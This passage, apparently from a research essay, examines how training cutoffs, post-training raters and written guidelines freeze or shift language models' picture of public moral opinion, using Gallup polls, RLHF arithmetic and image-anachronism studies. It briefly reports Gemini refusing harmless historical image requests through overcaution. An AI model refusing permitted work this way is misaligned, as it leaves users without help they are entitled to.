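Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about 7. The recent drop from 71% to 64% is about equal to that margin. It looks more likely to be real than the earlier drop from 67% to 63%, which had largely reversed a year later, because it has lasted for four polls. Acceptance averaged 68.7% in 2020–2022 and 63.3% in 2024–2026, a gap of about 5 points, which exceeds its margin of about 4. Support for legal same-sex marriage also fell, from 71% in 2023 to 65% in 2026.

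Most of the change came from Republicans. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), acceptance of gay or lesbian relations fell from 56% to 35% among Republicans between 2022 and 2026, and from 72% to 64% among independents. It hardly changed among Democrats, at 81%.

Suppose a model's corpus ends just after the poll of May 2022, and the model extends the trend. Acceptance had risen by 31 points in 21 years, or about 1.5 points a year:

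estimate for 2026 = 71% + 4 × 1.5 = 77%

The real figure was 62%, so the estimate would be 15 points too high. The next table compares two simple ways of guessing the 2026 figure from polls that end in different years.

| Last poll in the corpus | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last poll | 67% | 71% | 64% | 64% |
| Extend a straight line fitted to all polls since 2001 | 78% | 77% | 74% | 72% |

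Three years of lower figures reduce the line's estimate only from 77% to 72%, because the 22 earlier polls still largely determine its slope. Something similar could happen with text. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.*, an article on the 2024 poll, mentions a "recent halt" in the upward trend, but a corpus that ends in late 2024 could include it alongside two decades of reports about rising acceptance.

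Language models don't fit straight lines to polls, and the temporal flattening that Saha and colleagues found suggests they would extend the trend too little. A model that lags by several years could even come within a point of the 2026 figure by accident, with no information about the fall, because acceptance was 63% in 2015, 2017 and 2019. It would probably still overestimate acceptance among Republicans, whose views, according to Gallup, are back to about where they were between 2005 and 2014.

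### Adding up the delay

*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) uses simulated answers to Korean surveys that researchers generated with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in mid-2026. The model's stated cutoff is January 2025, so the newest Gallup poll it could have learned from was the one in May 2024. That poll was eight months old at the cutoff and 25 months old by June 2026. For anyone still using the model in December 2026, it would be 31 months old, and Gallup had published two newer polls by then.

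This is the shortest possible delay, because a model's effective cutoff is often earlier than its stated one.

### Models that answer as of an earlier year

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use the newest information in their training data. It used tables in Wikipedia to make 20,148 questions whose correct answers had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023, and compared each model's answers with the correct answers for every year. Meta's Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

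The model had learned many of the newer answers but didn't use them by default. The researchers fine-tuned it on the 2022 answers to about 5,000 questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly. Its score for 2022 on other questions then rose by up to 62%, even though the prompts named no year. Fine-tuning on answers for 2010 instead made its score for that year 2.8 times as high. A small amount of training can change which period's facts a model uses, but only among periods that its corpus covers.

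These were questions of fact, and it is unclear whether the method would work for moral views. Zhao and colleagues also improved the answers by stating the year in the prompt and adding a few example questions. Naming the year helped much less with estimates of public opinion. In tests by Saha and colleagues, it improved 20% to 44% of the estimates and made a similar share worse.

Later work on how models handle the current date suggests one reason. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to use a year given in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message, and tested it with 351 years. The model gave the correct current year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, always gave the correct year, but its verb tenses matched in 53.3% of cases.

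The researchers conclude that patterns a model learns from the structure of language in pretraining resist later change more than a stated date does. Models also learn moral judgments from a great many sentences, so these may resist change too, although the study did not test this.

If a prompt gives the date as May 2026 to a model trained on text up to 2022, the date shows that four years have passed, but not what happened to opinion in that time. If the model does adjust its estimate, it will probably continue the rise and move further from the real figure.

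### Surveys from before and after the cutoff

If a training cutoff limits what a model knows about opinion, the model should match surveys from before the cutoff better than later ones. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference using surveys of staff who monitor organizations' computers for attacks, conducted every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. Seven models simulated each year's respondents ten times. The researchers included GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data ended in 2021. The simulated answers matched the real ones poorly in every year, and the match did not get worse after the models' cutoffs.

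This result doesn't show that cutoffs are harmless, because a model that matches a survey poorly before its cutoff has little room to get worse. The surveys were also about tools, staffing and automation, so they provide little evidence about moral opinion.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) studied quickly changing opinion by comparing model predictions with five polls during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Nine model setups predicted daily how voters would rate the candidates. All nine overestimated the share of people who viewed Kamala Harris favorably. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls' average. Errors for Donald Trump were mostly smaller, and their direction depended on the poll.

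The researchers suggest that the models had learned from a decade of coverage of Trump, while Harris had become the candidate only months before. This fits the idea that models do worse on recent opinion. But the models could also have learned from media that favored Harris, and the study has no polls from before the cutoffs to distinguish the two explanations.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) ran the first half of a better test in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They had GPT-4o mini, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, estimate how 20 groups of Americans had answered 84 political questions in a 2022 survey. The average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible error). The survey results came out seven months before the cutoff, so the model may have learned some of them. The researchers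 plan to repeat the test with the 2024 survey, whose results came out in 2025.

Their results suggest that an unnoticed shift would matter most among conservatives. The model estimated the average position of very conservative people less accurately than that of any other ideological group, and the recent fall in Gallup's series came mainly from Republicans.

Even a matched pair of surveys would not fully isolate the effect of the cutoff. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) notes that survey questions and earlier results are public, and concludes that comparisons around a cutoff are not experimental controls. In Gallup's series, for example, a model that had learned the 2024 result could give the correct 64% for 2025 by repeating it, and would appear to have data on opinion after its cutoff.

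Errors can also have causes unrelated to dates. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that one model's simulated answers on gay marriage leaned toward the more socially acceptable side when compared with American election surveys from both 2020 and 2024. Rewording the question reduced the error for both years. If a model puts acceptance of gay relations at 71% in 2026, the figure may come from the 2022 poll or from a bias toward answers that sound more acceptable.

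### Web search and continued training

Web search should work well when a user asks what the public thinks, because a model can find Gallup's 2026 result on a public page and report 62%. But recent information doesn't always correct a model's estimate. In the study by Parikh and colleagues, models with internet access changed their predictions more often than those without it, but still overestimated Harris's favorability. These were 2024 models with separately added search tools, so current models may do better.

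Researchers can also put fresh survey answers into the prompt. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, deleted half the answers to survey questions and had models fill them in. They then estimated how strongly each opinion was linked to political ideology. With answers missing at random, the margins of error from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained the true value in 76% of cases when the prompt gave only a description of each respondent. Adding the real answers of ten similar respondents raised this to 91%. An ordinary statistical method reached 96% with far less computing power, so people who have fresh survey data may not need a language model for this task.

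The remaining option is to continue training the model on newer text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 114 monthly crawls of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first crawl, then updated it on each later crawl in turn. A model updated only on new text became much worse at predicting older pages. To prevent this, they mixed older text into each update, a method called *replay*. In one of the best versions, half of each update came from the newest crawl and half from all earlier ones. This version predicted web text nearly as well as a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

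Replay also limits how much a recent change of opinion can affect the model. In the larger experiments, the first crawl supplied 110 billion of the 440 billion training tokens, which left about 2.9 billion for each monthly update. Only half of each update, about 1.5 billion tokens, came from the newest crawl. That was about 0.3% of all training text, and many of the crawl's pages were old. The newest text probably has more influence than this share suggests because it comes last in training. Still, a developer who wants a model to retain older material has to keep training it on older opinions too.

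The best balance depended on the subject. Replaying old text helped on mathematics, where it stays useful, but hurt on fast-changing software questions. Moral topics on which opinion has recently shifted might behave more like the software questions, but Li and colleagues did not measure moral views. They also tested only base models, so the results don't show how updates would affect a post-trained chatbot.

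### Why a fact is easier to supply than a judgment

A new fact often replaces an old one completely. If a model's training data names the previous prime minister, one reliable page with the new name is enough to correct the answer. Moral judgments don't change with a new poll in this way. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 62% of Americans said gay relations were morally acceptable and 33% said they were wrong, and neither group has to change its mind because of the result. A model that receives these figures should update its estimate of public opinion, but the figures alone give it no moral reason to change its own judgment.

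A change in opinion also affects many answers that don't mention polls. Suppose a user asks how to tell Republican grandparents about a same-sex partner. The model has to predict how they might react, and its advice may be too optimistic if it learned about Republicans from text written around 2022. It could search for Gallup's figures by party, but the question contains no sign that those figures have changed. A question about the current prime minister, by contrast, obviously requires recent information.

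### Whether a model should follow every change

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that some uses of AI require models that reflect current opinion. American courts often ask how a "reasonable person" would have acted, and the paper explores whether models can help estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable. A model trained on old data would reflect past majorities, which the paper calls a "democratic lag". The paper recommends labeling models with their cutoff dates, avoiding them where attitudes are changing quickly, and retraining them regularly where necessary. Liu and colleagues also assume that models should reflect contemporary opinion.

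A developer of a general chatbot may have reasons to be more cautious. Polls are noisy, and a model that followed Gallup's series year by year would have become less accepting in 2019 and more accepting in 2020, although both changes were within the margin of error. People could also try to change the model's verdicts by publishing large amounts of text, which would be easier if the model quickly adopted whatever was common in the newest crawl. Users may also want advice about their own relationships to stay the same from one version to the next.

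The main disagreement is moral. Someone who thinks Americans were learning something true as acceptance of gay relations rose between 2001 and 2022 will not want a model to follow the later fall, while someone who sees the fall as a correction will. Having a model always follow the majority would avoid choosing between these views, but the model would have had to call gay relations wrong in 2001 and acceptable by 2010.

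## Post-training guidelines and raters as a record of their moment

In post-training, developers can use paid raters' preferences and written guidelines to change how a model answers moral questions, without waiting for newer web text. These preferences and guidelines also come from particular years. Training on ratings collected in 2026 could replace older values that a model learned in pretraining, but a developer who keeps using ratings from 2022 may preserve that year's preferences.

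### From a rater's choice to a changed answer

A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers with high scores.

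Suppose a husband asks whether his wife should take a job when he already earns enough. One reply calls it her decision and suggests talking about the housework. The other tells him that the job belongs to someone who needs it. A rater prefers the first. (The question and the numbers below are invented.) For each such pair, the reward model's penalty is

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply)

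The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first reply. If the reward model starts with scores of 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 43% and the loss is 0.85. Training moves the scores apart, and when they reach 1.5 and −0.5, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

In the last step, the language model gains from a high score but pays a penalty for moving away from its earlier behavior:

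objective = score − β × ln(new probability of the reply / old probability)

Training that fully maximized this would multiply the odds of the first reply by e^(difference in scores / β). Suppose the model initially gave both replies equally often, and 70% of raters prefer the first, so that the scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β at 1, the model would give the first reply 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it would give that reply nearly 5,000 times as often as the other. OpenAI set β to 0.02. Real training stops well before this limit, but it pushes in the same direction, so a reply preferred by a moderate majority of raters can become the one the model gives almost every time.

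Old text also kept some influence during post-training. To stop InstructGPT from losing other skills, the researchers mixed in passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, eight for every answer the model generated in training.

### Who rated InstructGPT's answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Roughly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

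The researchers had chosen the raters partly for agreeing with them. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive and ranked sample answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, aiming for about 75% agreement. The researchers also wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore state that the model follows the preferences of its raters and researchers, and don't claim that it follows "human values" in general. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model because they wrote most of the prompts, and the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI employees.

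Two InstructGPT raters agreed on the better answer 72.6% of the time. If opinion had split the same way on every pair, that rate would mean about 84% of raters favored one answer and 16% the other. But most pairs had only one rater, so the researchers usually could not tell a minority view from a mistake. A second group of contractors, who had not produced training data or taken a screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. This suggests the result holds for other contractors from the same two companies, but it doesn't show that people from another background or decade would agree.

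Very few of the ratings concerned moral questions. Among the prompts used to train the reward model, contractors labeled 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment and 7.7% as requests for opinionated content. If the first figure holds for all 33,000 prompts, about 365 were requests for a moral judgment. Most of what the model learned about values must then have come indirectly, from choices between stories, summaries and advice.

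Even the rating form reflects a particular time and place. Raters had to mark whether an answer denigrated a "protected class", a term from American anti-discrimination law. Its meaning has changed. For example, the US Supreme Court ruled only in 2020 that federal employment law protects gay and transgender workers.

### Opinions with and without feedback

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Some of the models were base models and others had learned from human feedback. Agreement was scored so that 1 is a perfect match, using the formula that Liu, Kaneko and Chu later applied to the World Values Survey. The table shows an OpenAI base model and two later OpenAI models trained with feedback.

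| Group of Americans | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift is relative, since the newest model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did. Its match with liberals fell by 0.053 and its match with very conservative people by 0.111, so the gap between the two groups widened from 0.002 to 0.060. The two income groups also switched places in how well the model matched them.

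The overall decline probably occurred because feedback exaggerates majorities. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%. For instance, it approved of Joe Biden with more than 99% probability, although real Democrats were more divided. When the researchers compared it with each group's most common answer instead of the full range of answers, it came close to liberals and moderates. The model thus gave typical liberal answers, but more uniformly than any group of liberals does.

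The young, educated raters of InstructGPT roughly match the groups that the later models resemble, but this doesn't establish that the raters caused the effect. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI had not published the ratings behind its commercial models or said who gave them. Descriptions of the models were also incomplete, so the base model and the later ones may differ in more than feedback. Feedback didn't always have this effect, since an AI21 Labs model trained with it still resembled the base models. All nine models, including those without feedback, matched people over 65 poorly, so the lack of older raters can't be the whole explanation.

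The study compared groups of people, not survey years, so it can't show that feedback replaced older opinions with newer ones. Favoring young people's opinions might look like such a shift on subjects where the young hold views that later spread, but on other subjects it would just be a bias toward the young. The models were also inconsistent, with both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 closest to conservatives on religion.

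More recent studies suggest that post-training still makes models worse at representing a range of opinion. In the 2026 tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the largest post-trained model simulated survey respondents less accurately than its base version, and Gong and colleagues found GPT-4o mini least accurate about very conservative Americans. Neither result shows the models' own verdicts, which have become harder to observe. Models from 2023 declined to answer multiple-choice questions as little as 1–2% of the time. GPT-5.5 often took no position in the free-form trial answers that Yakura and colleagues collected. The formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but written guidelines are one reason a model might now avoid taking sides.

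### Anthropic's principles of 2023 and 2026

Anthropic bases much of Claude's post-training on written principles. In its method, Constitutional AI, the model uses the principles to criticize and revise its own answers during training (Fortune, 2026). In 2023, Anthropic contrasted this with values "determined implicitly via large-scale human feedback" (quoted in ETCentric's *Anthropic Shares Details of Constitutional AI Used on Claude*). Written principles have the advantage that anyone can read them and see when they changed.

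The May 2023 list combined texts of very different ages, the oldest being the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the company chose such principles because they had broad agreement and came from a participatory process. One of them, which Update Gamers (2023) reproduces, was to choose the answer that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The word "brotherhood" comes from the Declaration's first article, and a drafter in 2023 would probably have kept the principle but picked a term that doesn't refer only to men.

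Anthropic added newer material to address problems that the drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights could not have foreseen. This material included Apple's terms of service and rules published by Google's DeepMind, according to Mobile World Live. Other additions responded to the model's behavior. When the model became too judgmental, Anthropic added a rule against that, according to The Decoder. A list like this therefore also reflects what annoyed its developers at the time. Anthropic called the list "neither finalized nor is it likely the best it can be", in a passage that Colwell quotes in *What Are The Principles*.

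In 2023, Anthropic had members of the public propose and vote on principles, and turned the results into an alternative list of 75 principles. Anthropic (2023) reports a high degree of consensus on most statements, although the participants formed two distinct opinion groups. If a developer repeated such an exercise with the same questions every few years, the results would show how the public's wishes for models were changing.

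In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that mostly explains reasons. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, write that by good values they don't mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They want the model to treat moral questions as open, much like unresolved problems in physics or mathematics, because "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". They also set out what the model should aim for under different views of ethics:

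- If a true ethics exists that binds all rational agents, the model should be good by that standard.
- If not, but humanity's moral traditions would converge as people developed them in ways they endorse, it should follow that consensus.
- Otherwise, it should follow the ideals in the document, as people committed to them would refine them through reflection.

None of these standards is the majority opinion of 2026. The developers also expect parts of their current thinking to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and they call the text a "perpetual work in progress". They say about as explicitly as developers could that they don't want to freeze the values of one year.

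The practical instructions depend on the present in less obvious ways. By default, the model should offer balanced information on political questions and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But consensus changes. In 1936, when 72% of Americans disapproved of working wives, a model with this instruction might have treated disapproval as the consensus, whereas today's consensus is approval. The model should also prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, although a term can lose its neutrality within a generation, as "mental retardation" did. And when it considers acting on its own judgment, it should strongly favor conventional behavior. The model has to work out from its training data what is neutral, agreed or conventional, so it can adopt the views of a period even if its guidelines take no position on marriage or abortion.

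### OpenAI's Model Spec on changing a user's mind

OpenAI has published dated versions of its guidelines, the Model Spec. Readers can compare them to trace OpenAI's position on the contested question of how far a model should try to influence people's opinions.

The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (May 2024) handled controversial subjects with defaults that developers and users could override. It explains that strict rules "simply aren't the right tool" for these subjects. One of the defaults was "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

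In February 2025, OpenAI instead put its guidance on such subjects under the heading "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the revision as a commitment to intellectual freedom, and thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that one of its new headings was "No topic is off limits". Models still must not steer users toward an agenda of their own. But they also should not avoid subjects in a way that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*.

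The change affects how a model should respond to a user who insists that wives should stay at home. Under the 2024 wording, the model should apparently inform the user and go no further. Under "Seek the truth together", it has more reason to examine the argument with the user, though neither phrase settles whether the user is right.

The timing suggests that the revision was partly a response to politics. Kowatek mentions political pressure as a possible reason, and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes the emphasis on neutrality as a response to heated complaints about the chatbot's replies. The new version included a sample answer to the question "Do Black lives matter?", an example that guideline writers would probably not have chosen before the slogan appeared in 2013.

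Later revisions dealt mostly with other subjects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize four of them.

| Date of revision | Main additions |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Limits on what AI agents may do without a user's agreement; changes based on public input |
| October 2025 | Responses to signs of delusion or mania; support for users' ties to other people |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
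| August 2026 | Handling of false or unsupported premises; clearer principles on relationships with teenagers |

These summaries show how quickly norms for chatbots were developing. Emotional reliance on a machine was hardly a public issue when the contractors ranked InstructGPT's answers, but by October 2025 OpenAI had a section on it. The summaries don't mention a new position on abortion, marriage or any other long-running moral dispute.

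OpenAI is more reserved about moral theory than Anthropic. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the Model Spec evolves and rejects the role of "adjudicating morality". The *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that its defaults will not suit all users and contexts. In OpenAI's pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed its rules and the model's behavior. Their comments led to some of the February 2025 changes, but OpenAI concedes that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

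Guidelines published on a given date also don't necessarily describe how models behave on that date. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "north star" and says that it is still bringing its systems into line with the text. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Revising a text doesn't by itself change a finished model, and older models can stay in use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, for example, but developers could still build products on it.

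### Newer values or preserved ones

Post-training could explain why models match recent surveys best in some tests. Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggested this but did not test it. The best support comes from subjects that raters can easily recognize. For example, overt descriptions of Black people became far more favorable from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. Developers also repeat post-training often. OpenAI updated the tone and style of its standard ChatGPT models four times between February and May 2026, partly in response to users' comments.

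The effect seems to be much weaker on things raters don't notice, such as hostile associations with African American English, which remained after the same feedback. Even on subjects that surveys cover directly, the four post-trained models that Daryani and colleagues tested lagged several years behind the latest survey on average. Some of that lag may come from the study's method, but it would be unexpected if post-training had thoroughly updated the models.

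Post-training may instead preserve the norms of one moment and pass them on. Collecting comparisons is expensive, so developers have a reason to reuse them. In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2's reward models partly on comparisons that Anthropic had published in 2022. A finished model can also pass on its preferences by producing training material. According to Enterprise AI World, Claude writes sample conversations and ranks possible answers, and Anthropic can use both to train later versions. Claude's role in training Talkie shows that a judge from one period can help train a model of another.

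These practices are well documented, but their effect on moral answers is not. A model that ranks answers for its successor may apply a new guideline correctly and so pass on the revised norm instead of the old one. The risk of preserving the old norm is greater with stored human comparisons, because nobody revises them when the guidelines change.

Because training exaggerates majorities, even a partial reuse of old ratings could have a large effect. Suppose that 70% of raters in 2022 preferred an affectionate reply to a lonely user, and that only 40% do in 2026. A developer combines three old comparisons with every new one:

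share preferring the affectionate reply = 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 40% = 62.5%

The new model might then be affectionate nearly every time, although most current raters object. The majority of comparisons would change sides only when old ones made up less than a third of the total, and the model's answers could then change abruptly. Tests of successive models would show no change and then a sudden shift, even if opinion had moved gradually.

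Researchers could measure how much of this happens by asking new raters to re-rank published comparisons from 2022. The new raters would need to resemble the old ones in age, education and nationality, or a difference between groups could be mistaken for a change over time. If the majority preference reversed on some pairs, researchers could train one copy of a base model on the old rankings and another on the new ones, then compare both models' answers with successive survey waves.

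## How models depict and judge the past

Post-training can also carry present-day norms into a model's depictions of earlier periods. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot for an image of a German soldier from 1943. According to the economics website Econlib, the four images Gemini returned included a Black man and an Asian woman in Nazi-era uniform. Such errors affect moral judgment as well as factual accuracy, because judging people in the past requires some idea of what they did and what they could have known.

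### The Gemini images of February 2024

Other requests failed in the same way. The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) reports that the prompt "a US senator from the 1800s" produced images of what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman senator, who was white, served in 1922. Accurate pictures would show almost only white men, although two Black men served in the 1870s. The Verge objects that the images erase a real history of discrimination. A pupil who saw them would have no reason to suspect that women had been kept out of the Senate.

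In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that two things went wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users worldwide ask for pictures of, say, someone walking a dog, but that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. For instance, Gemini declined when The Verge asked for "an American president from the 1800s".

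Google's tuning of Gemini addressed a real problem. The Verge cites a *Washington Post* investigation in which an image generator drew only white people, nearly all of them men, when asked for "a productive person". Google's correction suited requests about the present, but Gemini also applied it to requests about 1943.

Google stopped Gemini from generating people and apologized a day later, on February 23, according to The Star's *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes ‘overcompensate’ for diversity* (2024). It restored the feature later that year with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements, better evaluation sets, "clear product principles" and exercises in which testers try to provoke failures. It gives no error rates and doesn't describe the principles, so outsiders can't tell from it what determines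 when the model shows a range of people.

Experiments with other image models show the same trade-off. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked for pictures of people who took part in historical events. They compared the racial groups in each picture with those that Wikipedia articles indicated had been present. Without a request for diversity, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was right about the presence or absence of 64.9% of the groups, or about 4.5 out of seven. Adding the request lowered this to about 56%, or 4.0 groups. Accuracy rose to 69%, even with the request, when a language model first looked up who had taken part and added those facts to the prompt. The request had lowered accuracy mainly because the prompt didn't specify where diversity was accurate.

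By 2025, image models seem to have shown too little diversity more often than they repeated Gemini's error of adding it where it didn't fit. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested nine image models on 60 short prompts. Some prompts, such as "farmer", leave a person's sex and race open, while others, such as "pope" or "samurai", largely settle one of them. Nearly all the models rarely added misplaced diversity, but they also showed too little when the prompt left room for it. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety and made the most misplaced additions. Results were best when a language model decided which traits a prompt left open and rewrote the prompt accordingly.

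### Headphones in the 18th century

Anachronisms also appear in models that nobody has tuned for diversity. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three openly available image models to generate pictures of 100 everyday activities in ten periods, from the 17th century to the 21st. Each model generated ten pictures of each activity in each period, for a total of 30,000. A language model listed objects that would be out of place in each scene, such as headphones for someone listening to music in the 18th century. Three other models then checked each picture for these objects and decided by majority vote.

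An automatic check flagged anachronisms in 20% of the 19th-century pictures and 25% of the 1930s pictures made by Stable Diffusion 3, the worst of the three image models. These rates are rough, because the check agreed with human judges only 75% of the time. Some objects, such as audio devices, appeared almost every time the language model had listed them as possible anachronisms. The activity in the prompt apparently influenced the picture more than the date did.

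The models also copied the look of surviving records. One drew 93% of its 17th-century scenes as engravings, and all three mostly used black and white for the 1910s and 1930s. When the researchers asked the model that favored engravings for photorealism and discouraged black and white, it mostly produced paintings for the 1930s. Black-and-white images can make people of the 1930s seem more remote than they were, even though the lack of color isn't a factual error.

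De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also compared the proportions of men and women in the pictures with estimates for each period. They used estimates from GPT-4o because no records cover so many activities and periods. One model, FLUX.1, showed more men cooking in earlier centuries, and more women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries, than GPT-4o estimated. This part of the study therefore compares one model's depiction of history with another model's estimates.

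*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) used human raters instead. The researchers asked five image models to depict subjects such as a building just before or after its demolition, or a map of Europe in 1938. No model depicted the time correctly in more than 75% of images in any category, and for historical maps the figure was as low as 15%. The researchers left people out to avoid questions of stereotyping, so their results don't show how often errors like Gemini's occur. Both studies used models released between 2022 and 2024, and current commercial products may do better.

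A model that recognizes anachronisms could help filter them out, but a model can spot a modern object in an old photograph without concluding that it is out of place. For *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a modern object, such as a drone or a traffic cone, into each of 1,600 old photographs. They asked 18 models whether the object was there and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period. Llama-3.2-11B was among the best at spotting the objects, but when it correctly reported one, it called the scene inconsistent only 22.8% of the time. The figure was 73.8% for GPT-4o, 92.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88.9% for human judges.

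The better models accepted most photographs to which the researchers had added an object from the right period, so they weren't simply rejecting every edited image. Park and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers on a set of difficult cases. The explanations mentioned the inserted object for 94% of correct answers but only 8.5% of wrong ones. Most explanations of wrong answers therefore left out an object that the same model could report when asked about it directly.

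A model's depiction of the past can also reflect outdated scholarship rather than present-day views. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, Magnani and Clindaniel (2025) generated hundreds of texts and images about a day in the life of a Neanderthal and compared them with 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works from 1923 to 2023. For each kind of output, they averaged the 20 publication years whose abstracts were most similar. The average fell in the early 1960s for GPT-3.5 texts and in the late 1980s and early 1990s for DALL-E 3 images. In one of the texts, the men hunt large game while the women gather plants, a claim about gender roles as well as diet.

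The 20 years were a quarter of all the years with abstracts, so 20 picked at random would average somewhere between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. The dates for the texts fall well before that range and those for the images slightly after it, so only the texts give much reason to think the model relied on old scholarship.

### Imitating the prose of 1914

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a modern model can write as people did before the First World War. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, dated most of the real passages to the early 20th century and most of GPT-4o's continuations to the 21st. On a measure of the difference between the two sets of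 estimates, where 0 means identical, GPT-4o scored 0.31 when given one example of period prose and 0.35 when given twenty.

Fine-tuning worked far better on this test. GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from the period, scored 0.002. GPT-1914, a small model that the researchers trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. But a program that estimates dates may respond mostly to vocabulary and sentence structure, so the researchers turned to human readers.

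The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that writers at the time often explained as a fungal disease. Others described non-European places, and such descriptions tended to generalize about race. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and had three models answer it. Three experts then judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They found this difficult, particularly for attitudes. In the paper's words, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

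In a second test, new experts saw three models' answers alongside the real passage and had to pick the real one.

| Source of the passage | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Real prose from 1905–1914 | not judged | 56% |

If the fine-tuned answers had been indistinguishable from real prose, readers would have picked each about 43% of the time. Many readers did mistake the fine-tuned model's answers for real prose, but too few to reach that rate. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning teaches a period's wording more readily than its points of view. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text.

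### Asking a model to ignore later years

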